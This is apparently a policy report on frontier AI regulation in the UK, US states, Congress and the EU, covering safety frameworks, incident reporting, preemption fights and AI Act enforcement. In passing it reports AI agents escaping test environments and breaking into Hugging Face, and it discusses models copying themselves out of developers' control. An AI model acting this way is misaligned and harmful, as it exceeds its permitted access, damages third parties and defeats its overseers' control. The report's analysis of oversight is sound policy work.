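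It would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered that model only to American organizations, so a law that made testing a condition of sale in Britain would not have applied. *Guardrails for growth* notes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach. The EU does have an AI law, yet its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited months for the older Mythos 5 and still had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September. (ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, so this is only a rough comparison.)

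AISI's expertise and good record with Anthropic didn't help with Mythos 5.1 either, because the White House wanted American officials to see new models first. Keegan McBride, who also works at the Tony Blair Institute, called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". He may be too pessimistic, since AISI regained access in October, but a minister obtained that access by talking to Washington and could lose it the same way. The White House policy favored American testers over AISI, which Business Standard calls the world's best-funded government AI body. One of those testers, CAISI, had an eighth of AISI's funding and no permanent director.

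The separate regulator that Byrne's committee proposes could preserve some of the companies' trust in AISI. Nuclear power was similarly divided between an industry institute that gave advice and a federal commission that could close a plant. But if AISI had to pass its findings to the regulator, companies would soon treat it as part of the regulator. Otherwise, the regulator would need its own testers, who are scarce.

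Critics also worry that companies could use an institute's test as an endorsement. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and a customer could easily take "tested by the government" to mean "passed". There is less evidence of this than of refusals. In the clearest example, the British government answered questions about Mythos 5.1 by pointing out that AISI had tested Astra.

Accountability to Parliament has also been weak. In his letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked to meet AISI in July and had only just received a reply, which offered a date when MPs would be away.

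AISI could reduce both problems without a new law by publishing a list of the frontier models it requested, when it received each one, and whether it finished testing before release. Refusals would immediately become public, and nobody could mistake an unfinished test for approval. But AISI depends on developers' goodwill, so it has a reason not to embarrass them. Ministers have also been cautious, and have never confirmed that AISI lost access to any models beyond Mythos 5.1.

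## American laws that followed company frameworks

State legislatures can pass laws without any company's permission, whereas AISI and CAISI need a developer's permission to test a model. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to do some of what they used to do voluntarily. Tam's *United States* lists New York, Illinois and Connecticut as the other states with laws in this area. Congress has not decided whether to add to these laws or displace them.

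### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first tried to bind frontier developers in 2024, with the bill SB 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and follow it, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

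Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks, so requiring a written safety plan wasn't new. But the shutdown duty and the yearly audit went beyond what most companies had promised.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the vetoed bill's safety plan and incident reports but dropped its shutdown duty and audit. The main requirements apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A company may rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

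Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve co-authors, describes the thinking behind the law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and makes them disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check what they claim. One purpose is to produce evidence for later laws. SB 53 is therefore close to the disclosure law in the earlier example, which cost little and told legislators sooner whether they needed a full law. (Since working on the report, one of the co-authors has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another co-author has joined the Office of Emergency Services.)

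### What other states added

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul had it changed to be closer to California's law before signing it in December. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent compliance audit from 2028. Connecticut's law is narrower and, according to Tam, focuses on internal channels for reporting risks and on protecting whistleblowers.

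Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed ways to decide who counts as an auditor. Under SB 813, the state would approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Under AB 1405, AI auditors would have to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. As introduced, neither bill would have required developers to undergo an audit.

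The table shows which American actor first adopted each of the main duties, counting bills that a legislature passed even if the governor vetoed them.

| Duty | Who had it first | What state law added |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Companies, from 2023 | A duty to publish one and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation in California |
| Capability thresholds | Companies, from 2023 | A duty to explain them, though each company still chooses the level |
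| Incident reports to government | Legislators, in SB 1047 | A deadline of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Whistleblower protection | Legislators, in general employment law and then SB 1047 | Protection for staff who report catastrophic risks |
| Outside audit of compliance | Legislators, in SB 1047 | A yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 |

Of the five duties, companies were first with those that describe their own engineering, while legislators were first with those that let an outsider find out about a failure or punish it. Few companies would volunteer to report themselves on a deadline. Safety institutes were not first with any of the five. They have contributed testing methods, which these laws mostly leave to the companies.

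### Did the law change what companies promise?

California's fines could lead companies to keep their promises more carefully or to make fewer of them, but there is little evidence either way. The law's clearest effect on a company's documents is Anthropic's separate compliance framework. If the state can enforce only that framework, Anthropic has divided its promises into some that are binding and others that it can change more freely, as it did when it dropped the pledge to pause.

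SaferAI scored 12 company frameworks in 2025, before the law applied to any company, and nobody seems to have repeated the exercise since. A second round could compare companies above the $500 million threshold, which the law regulates most strictly, with smaller ones that signed the same Seoul commitments. If the large companies' scores fell while the smaller companies' scores stayed the same, the fines would be the likely cause.

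The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53's main duties cover.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California brought the first big enforcement action after the Hugging Face breach. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business conduct. The suit apparently was not brought under SB 53. Bonta calls the breach "only one of 80 known incidents".

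Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models or to hand over profits would matter much more.

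One likely reason for relying on older law is that SB 53 mostly defines critical incidents by the harm they cause. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face breach injured nobody. The Unfair Competition Law has no such test. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, and *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the company misled and endangered the public.

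If the court agrees, a voluntary commitment will be partly enforceable without any new law. That would strengthen companies' existing promises, but it would also reward companies that made none, since a company that never promised careful testing can't have lied about it. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet ruled.

### Floors, ceilings and a reporting deadline

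Suppose a state requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, and Congress then passes a law that gives them 15 days. Developers in that state would have 15 days if the federal law is a ceiling, because it would override the state's rule, but 72 hours if it is a floor, because the stricter state rule would survive. If the state instead allowed 15 days and the federal law 72 hours, developers would have 72 hours in either case, because the federal rule would displace the weaker state one.

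New York has set a reporting deadline of 72 hours and California one of 15 days. A developer that operates in both states will probably write one report and send it everywhere by the earlier deadline. If federal law sets only a minimum that states can exceed, the strictest large state can therefore set the effective standard for the whole country.

It isn't always clear which rule is stricter. Suppose a state requires reports within 72 hours but only if someone is hurt, while federal law allows 15 days but also covers near misses. A developer could comply with both. But if the federal law displaces every less protective state rule, in practice a judge would have to decide whether faster reports on fewer incidents are more or less protective, and that would probably take a year or two of litigation.

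*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argued for a national standard at a debate on 1 December, saying that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. This may be true of age-verification rules, one of his examples, but it is a weak argument against the frontier laws, whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue.

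Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, took the other side and called the states "laboratories of democracy". He wants them to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines, the main subject of the frontier laws, to the federal government.

### Attempts to override the states without a statute

After the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, the Trump administration tried to restrain the states without a new law.

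The December executive order that set up a task force against state AI laws also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. Broadband Breakfast reported that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a state AI law wherever the two conflicted.

Political pressure worked faster against state legislation than either legal theory. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required large developers in Utah to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let mistreated whistleblowers sue them. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. A House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

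The letter did not legally preempt anything, and another legislature could have ignored it. It worked in a state controlled by the president's party, but Fiefia still plans to bring the bill back. He beat a sitting state senator in a June primary, 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent.

### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would bar states from regulating how companies develop AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use the models. In exchange, Congress would impose much of what the states had required, along with additional requirements.

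The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and disclose their risk assessments before each release. Every six months, a licensed auditor with full access to staff, records and systems would have checked whether they were following the framework. Broadband Breakfast reports fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, a 30-day violation could cost the smallest covered company $30 million, which is about 6 percent of its yearly revenue and thirty times California's maximum for one violation. The draft would also have established CAISI in law.

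Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call points out that the bill does not distinguish federalizing state laws from preempting them. State enforcement does matter, though, because a state could have taken a developer to court under the federal rules. But it could not have tightened those rules after an incident like the one at Hugging Face seven weeks later.

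Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn the states' floor into a federal ceiling. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed the freeze in a letter. The next day, groups in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts urged her to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

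### How the FRONTIER Act became a floor

Obernolte and Trahan moved the draft's safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act in July. In a release copied by Capitol Releases, the sponsors said seven weeks of feedback had led them to narrow the preemption. The act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits, and incident reports. General laws, rules on the use of AI, and protections for minors would survive. But the three areas cover most of what the state frontier laws do.

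The proposed FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports. It would also give the government emergency power to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

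ARI objected that the override of state law would start at once, whereas the market for private auditors would take years to develop. For example, if Congress passed such a law in 2027 and federal audits began in 2029, developers might escape the Illinois audits due in 2028 and face no federal audits until the following year. (This assumes that the clause would override laws already passed, which is debatable because it uses the word "new".) Although the July bill would have taken less power from the states than the June draft, ARI pointed out that the bill's preemption had no expiry date.

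In August, after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version with a federal floor. Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that it also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In her release, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised to publish the full text later.

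The same day, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Celeste Maloy, the Republican, likes that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Utah's senate had dropped Fiefia's bill nine months earlier under pressure from a Republican White House, so the party is divided on state safeguards.

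| Federal proposal | State rules it would displace | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, July 2025 | AI laws in general | Ten years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Rules on developing AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No expiry date |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 summary | Only rules weaker than the federal one | Not stated |
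| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | No stronger state protections | Not stated |

### A bill written by a developer

Besides publishing a framework for legislators to copy, Anthropic has written a bill. Politico published the draft on 16 October, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report major incidents and undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft borrows language from California's laws and would override some state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

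Anthropic's draft differs most from the FRONTIER Act, the July bill, in how the government could stop a model. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce issues an order and defends it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The administration had restricted Anthropic's newest models by directive in June.

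Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release and could forestall stronger regulation. The criticism of the power to block releases is convincing, because a court hearing takes time and a released model can do damage within hours. It is less clear that the bill would have forestalled much, since it was an early draft with several stronger rival proposals.

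Six weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined tougher measures. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he now wants government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests, evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

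The election on 3 November fell between the two proposals. The larger offer after the election fits the forestalling models' prediction, but Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, so the election may have changed little.

### What the Democratic majorities can do

In January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress can override a veto by President Trump with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The table shows how many votes each kind of law would need from the other party if everyone in the sponsoring party supported it.

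| Law | Extra votes in the Senate | Extra votes in the House |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic bill with a floor, signed by the president | 4 Republicans | None |
| The same bill over a veto | 11 Republicans | 31 Republicans |
| Republican bill with a ceiling, signed by the president | 16 Democrats | 45 Democrats |

Winning over the four Republicans looks achievable. Wiblin names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have led on AI, and thinks an AI bill could probably reach 60 votes. He thinks a veto would be much harder to overcome without watering the bill down. The votes for a ceiling also look unlikely, especially since Democratic leaders will decide which bills come to the House floor.

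Neither party can therefore easily pass the law it prefers, and until that changes, the state laws remain in force. Democrats could get around a veto threat by attaching AI rules to a must-pass bill, such as the yearly defense bill. They can also start with measures that both parties support. Wiblin suggests security against the theft of models, and perhaps whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches.

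The majorities will be able to investigate without needing a signature. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats and outside groups have signaled that oversight will cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Subpoenas could show whether developers followed their frameworks, which outsiders have mostly had to guess from public documents. However, Democrats have not agreed on who would investigate, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdiction.

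The state results may matter sooner. Democrats won the attorney general races in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. If Bonta's suit succeeds, those five attorneys general will have an example of how to use general law against a developer without waiting for their legislatures.

### Codification and the companies' own standard

When a legislature writes company practice into law, it may lock in a standard that the companies chose for their own convenience. SB 53 gives some support to this worry because it makes a company follow a framework whose contents it largely decides. Even the twice-yearly audits in the June draft would have checked developers against their own frameworks. A company with a weak framework could pass every audit, much as a chemical plant could meet Responsible Care's codes without cutting its emissions.

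But SB 53 doesn't fix the level of safety. A company can lower its standard by publishing a new version with its reasons, or raise it in the same way. What the law fixes is who decides, and California may soon change that. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency, working with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, recommended binding minimum standards for every large frontier developer. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, gives the other main proposals:

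- independent evaluators, licensed by the state, would examine each company continuously and show the state their findings;
- the state could order a shutdown if danger was imminent and the company wasn't acting;
- the deadline for most incident reports would fall from 15 days to two, and any loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt;
- the state could cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI systems doing AI research.

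Three of these are stronger versions of measures Newsom vetoed in 2024: outside audits, a shutdown provision and a reporting deadline of hours or a few days. So codifying the companies' practice did not stop California from going further. It may have helped, since one purpose of SB 53 was to gather evidence for a stronger law, though the summer's breaches strengthened the case more.

These are still recommendations. The legislature is due back on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to strengthen the state's AI rules, and he welcomed the plan but did not mention its cap on AI research. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could speed it up with a two-thirds vote, or the governor could call a special session, after which a law takes effect in about three months. Wiblin, who campaigns for the plan, thinks the normal timetable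 would be too slow.

Other proposals have changed SB 53's definitions less than the rest of the law. Utah's bill and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Utah's bill, the June draft and Anthropic's framework for legislation all use the same revenue threshold of $500 million. The June draft and Anthropic's bill share California's definition of a catastrophe, including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in damage. These numbers seem to come from legislators rather than from any company's framework, but they suit companies well enough. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A law that covers only risks of that size might therefore do little about the kind of incident that developers had in 2026.

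Lock-in would be a more serious danger if a federal law set a ceiling, barring states from adopting stricter rules. California took about a year to propose stronger rules than SB 53, and could do so because it still had the power to. Congress has not yet passed a frontier law and would probably be slow to revise one. If it wrote company practice into a ceiling, states could not raise the standard even if they saw it fail. A weak federal standard would do much less harm as a floor, because the strictest state's standard would still be the effective one.

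### Is a ceiling getting harder to pass?

In May 2026, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology law think tank, said of the states' differing laws that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Events since then fit his prediction. The proposals in Congress went from a ten-year moratorium to a three-year freeze, then to three areas of regulation, and finally to a floor, while California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws.

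State laws could have this effect because they give officials a reason to defend them. An attorney general who enforces a law doesn't want to lose it, and the legislators who wrote it will object, as 203 of them did in June. A federal ceiling of 15 days is also a more visible loss if it removes a state's existing 72-hour rule than if it only prevents the state from adopting one.

However, the three frontier laws can't explain preemption's worst defeat. No governor had signed any of them when senators voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium in July 2025. The senators were defending state laws on other subjects, and some of the 99 may have given up on the moratorium once it was clear that it would lose.

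They are also only one possible reason why Trahan changed her position in November. By then her constituents had protested, ARI had run advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Democrats had won both houses. She might well have moved to supporting a floor even if Illinois had never passed its law.

More state laws also give companies more reason to lobby for a federal ceiling, at least if the laws differ. CCIA claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that rests on the group's own assumptions. The more closely states copy each other, the less a single national rule would save. New York and Illinois followed California's design, so frontier developers face fairly similar duties in all three states. If California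 adopts its November plan and the others don't follow, their laws will differ more and the industry will have more reason to seek a ceiling.

State laws can also disappear without any federal statute. Colorado rewrote its AI Act while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the old one, and the privacy group EPIC complained that the rewrite removed important safety and testing requirements. Jung is probably right about the direction, but the summer's incidents and the election shaped the sequence in Congress at least as much as the number of state laws did.

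## European law that came before its technical standards

The European Union started with a law, whereas American states copied much of their frontier law from frameworks that companies had already published. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with broadly worded duties, and others then had to work out what compliance would involve. A group of experts did this for general-purpose models in less than a year, but the technical standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were so late that the EU postponed the duties for those systems.

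### General duties and a code to explain them

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on the model. A developer reading these rules in 2024 couldn't tell which tests to run, who should see the results or how soon to report an accident.

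The Act left those details to a code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), nine independent experts appointed by the European Commission, led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to their statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the work took nine months. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began to apply.

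Companies had little time to read the final code, but nobody could fine them for another year. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. The Commission has also shown that it will fine large American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million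 under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Companies must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign the voluntary code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that refuses to sign has to show compliance some other way. Even for a company that signs, following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

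A signature affects only how a company proves that it complies with the law. Unlike the promises in the forestalling models, it can't prevent the law, because the law already exists.

### Who influenced the drafts?

In the March 2025 *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs wrote that they had refined the commitments after reviewing feedback on the second draft, while keeping the code's objectives. They invited comments for the final round through a survey, working group meetings and workshops for model providers. The workshops gave providers an extra way to reach the drafters, which might have given them more influence than researchers or civil society groups.

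Under the final text, companies can deliver a safety report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks they are acting in good faith and they send an interim version. Outside researchers gained protection from retaliation when they publish their findings. These provisions don't prove that either group's lobbying worked, since the drafters could have come up with them on their own. To measure influence, someone would have to match changes between drafts to requests in the comments.

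### What the code adds to company frameworks

A company that already had a framework would recognize much of the safety chapter. A signatory has to define levels of dangerous capability, test its models against them and describe the safeguards each level requires. It also has to write a report on each model, like the ones many developers already published.

The code goes further than the companies' own frameworks where those were weakest. The table compares the code with Stelling and colleagues' 2025 findings on 12 frameworks.

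| Subject | Company frameworks | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet | Nine of 12 score zero | A structured search for other risks, and open-ended tests |
| How much risk is acceptable | None scores as high as 25 percent | Measurable levels, a safety margin and a written justification |
| Outside evaluators' right to publish | None promises it without interference | The company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days |
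| Executive in charge of monitoring risk | Median score of zero; only Anthropic describes a similar post in detail | An executive who doesn't also run research or products |
| Internal audit | Seven of 12 score zero | An internal audit function or an equivalent |

The AI Office will presume that the arrangement in the last two rows is good enough, but a company may organise itself differently if it can justify its choice.

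The code is also more specific about theft. Companies must protect their models against, among others, attackers about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. But a model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. This makes sense because a thief could download the better model for free. One company's open release can therefore remove the duty from several others, even if that company never signed the code.

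The deadlines for reporting serious incidents have no close equivalent in the frameworks. Each runs from the day a company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's control;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

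Unlike California's law, the code says a break-in must be reported even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, so if the code covers breaches that begin in a test, a first report would have been due by 26 July at the latest.

A signatory must also stop development or release if it judges the risk unacceptable, and must add safeguards and reassess the risk before continuing (Samwald et al.). Anthropic signed the code before February 2026, when it dropped its own pledge to pause, so a version of that pledge survives on paper in Europe. This version is loose because Anthropic decides what risk is acceptable, though it must justify its decision to the AI Office.

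Many of the code's requirements get stricter as the industry improves. Tests and risk estimates must be at least "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond the practices that leading developers already accept. If one company invents a better test for biological risks, its rivals may have to match it without any new law. This partly solves the problem of legislating before the details exist. But companies still supply most of the content of these requirements, and they still have an incentive to hide what they could afford.

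Under the code, the public may learn less than the AI Office does. The Office gets the framework without redactions, and normally the model reports too. Companies have to publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, the largest developers must publish the framework itself.

### Who signed

As of September 2026, the Commission's list of signatories has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, Nvidia and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list. Of the six companies that joined the White House accord, three signed the whole code, one signed a single chapter and two did not sign.

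Mistral had not produced the safety framework it promised in Seoul when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, European law now requires it to give the AI Office a framework or prove its compliance another way.

Refusing to sign the code has had no visible penalty so far, and the two companies now in most trouble with the Commission, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed it. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to have signed or to comply with the three chapters in another way. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. A company that hasn't signed probably spends more on lawyers and has less certainty about the result, but nobody has published figures.

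### Why the other standards were late

For high-risk systems, the Act relies on technical standards from Europe's standards bodies. These are supposed to turn a duty such as adequate accuracy into something a manufacturer can measure. The standards weren't ready in time, so the EU postponed the duties in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. Most high-risk duties moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for systems built into regulated products moved by a year, to 2 August 2028.

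The code was easier to write than the standards. Its nine drafters could settle disagreements themselves, whereas a standards committee needs broad agreement among its members. The code's safety chapter covers a handful of companies, many of which had already written frameworks that the drafters could adapt. The high-risk rules cover employers, banks, hospitals and manufacturers, whose products differ and can cause harm in different ways.

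The code's drafters also left more undecided. They could ask for "appropriate" safeguards and let each company explain what was appropriate, whereas an engineer certifying a medical device needs a method and a number. The code was finished sooner partly because its drafters postponed hard decisions until the AI Office has to judge a particular company. This seems to me the most important difference, because a faster standards committee would still have had to choose the numbers.

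A plain ban needs less preparation. The Omnibus also prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that this ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. But the Commission was still collecting comments on draft guidelines when the ban began, and the deadline for comments was five weeks later.

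The details of the postponed duties may come earlier. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has drafted a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems will have to carry out. Comments on the draft close in January 2027, more than ten months before the duty applies.

Postponement delays protection and also rewards the companies that waited. Those that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to. In Laufer and colleagues' model of safety floors, companies invest because they know the rule before they start. Companies will invest less if they expect the date to move again.

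### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office. Companies seem to have drawn more attention by staying silent than by not joining the code.

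If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself, which requires expertise and equipment. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and the national authorities, and etailment reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models. Both matter because, as the signatories of an open letter summarised by Uuk point out, the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

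The summer's breaches soon became the main issue. cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission at first confirmed requests without naming the companies. In October it became public that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe.

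Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. That leaves a serious gap in the code's deadlines, since a five-day limit can't start until the company notices the breach.

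KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) says that the Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission has not fined anyone under these rules.

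It may first have to show that the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act exempts some research, and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market.

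A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, a company would have no duties until an agent had escaped, even though the precautions that could have prevented the escape are part of the test.

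Bloomberg's sources suggest a better argument, that the breaches show a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code supports this argument because signatories agreed to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release. But the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act, so if the companies go to court, judges will decide what the Act itself covers.

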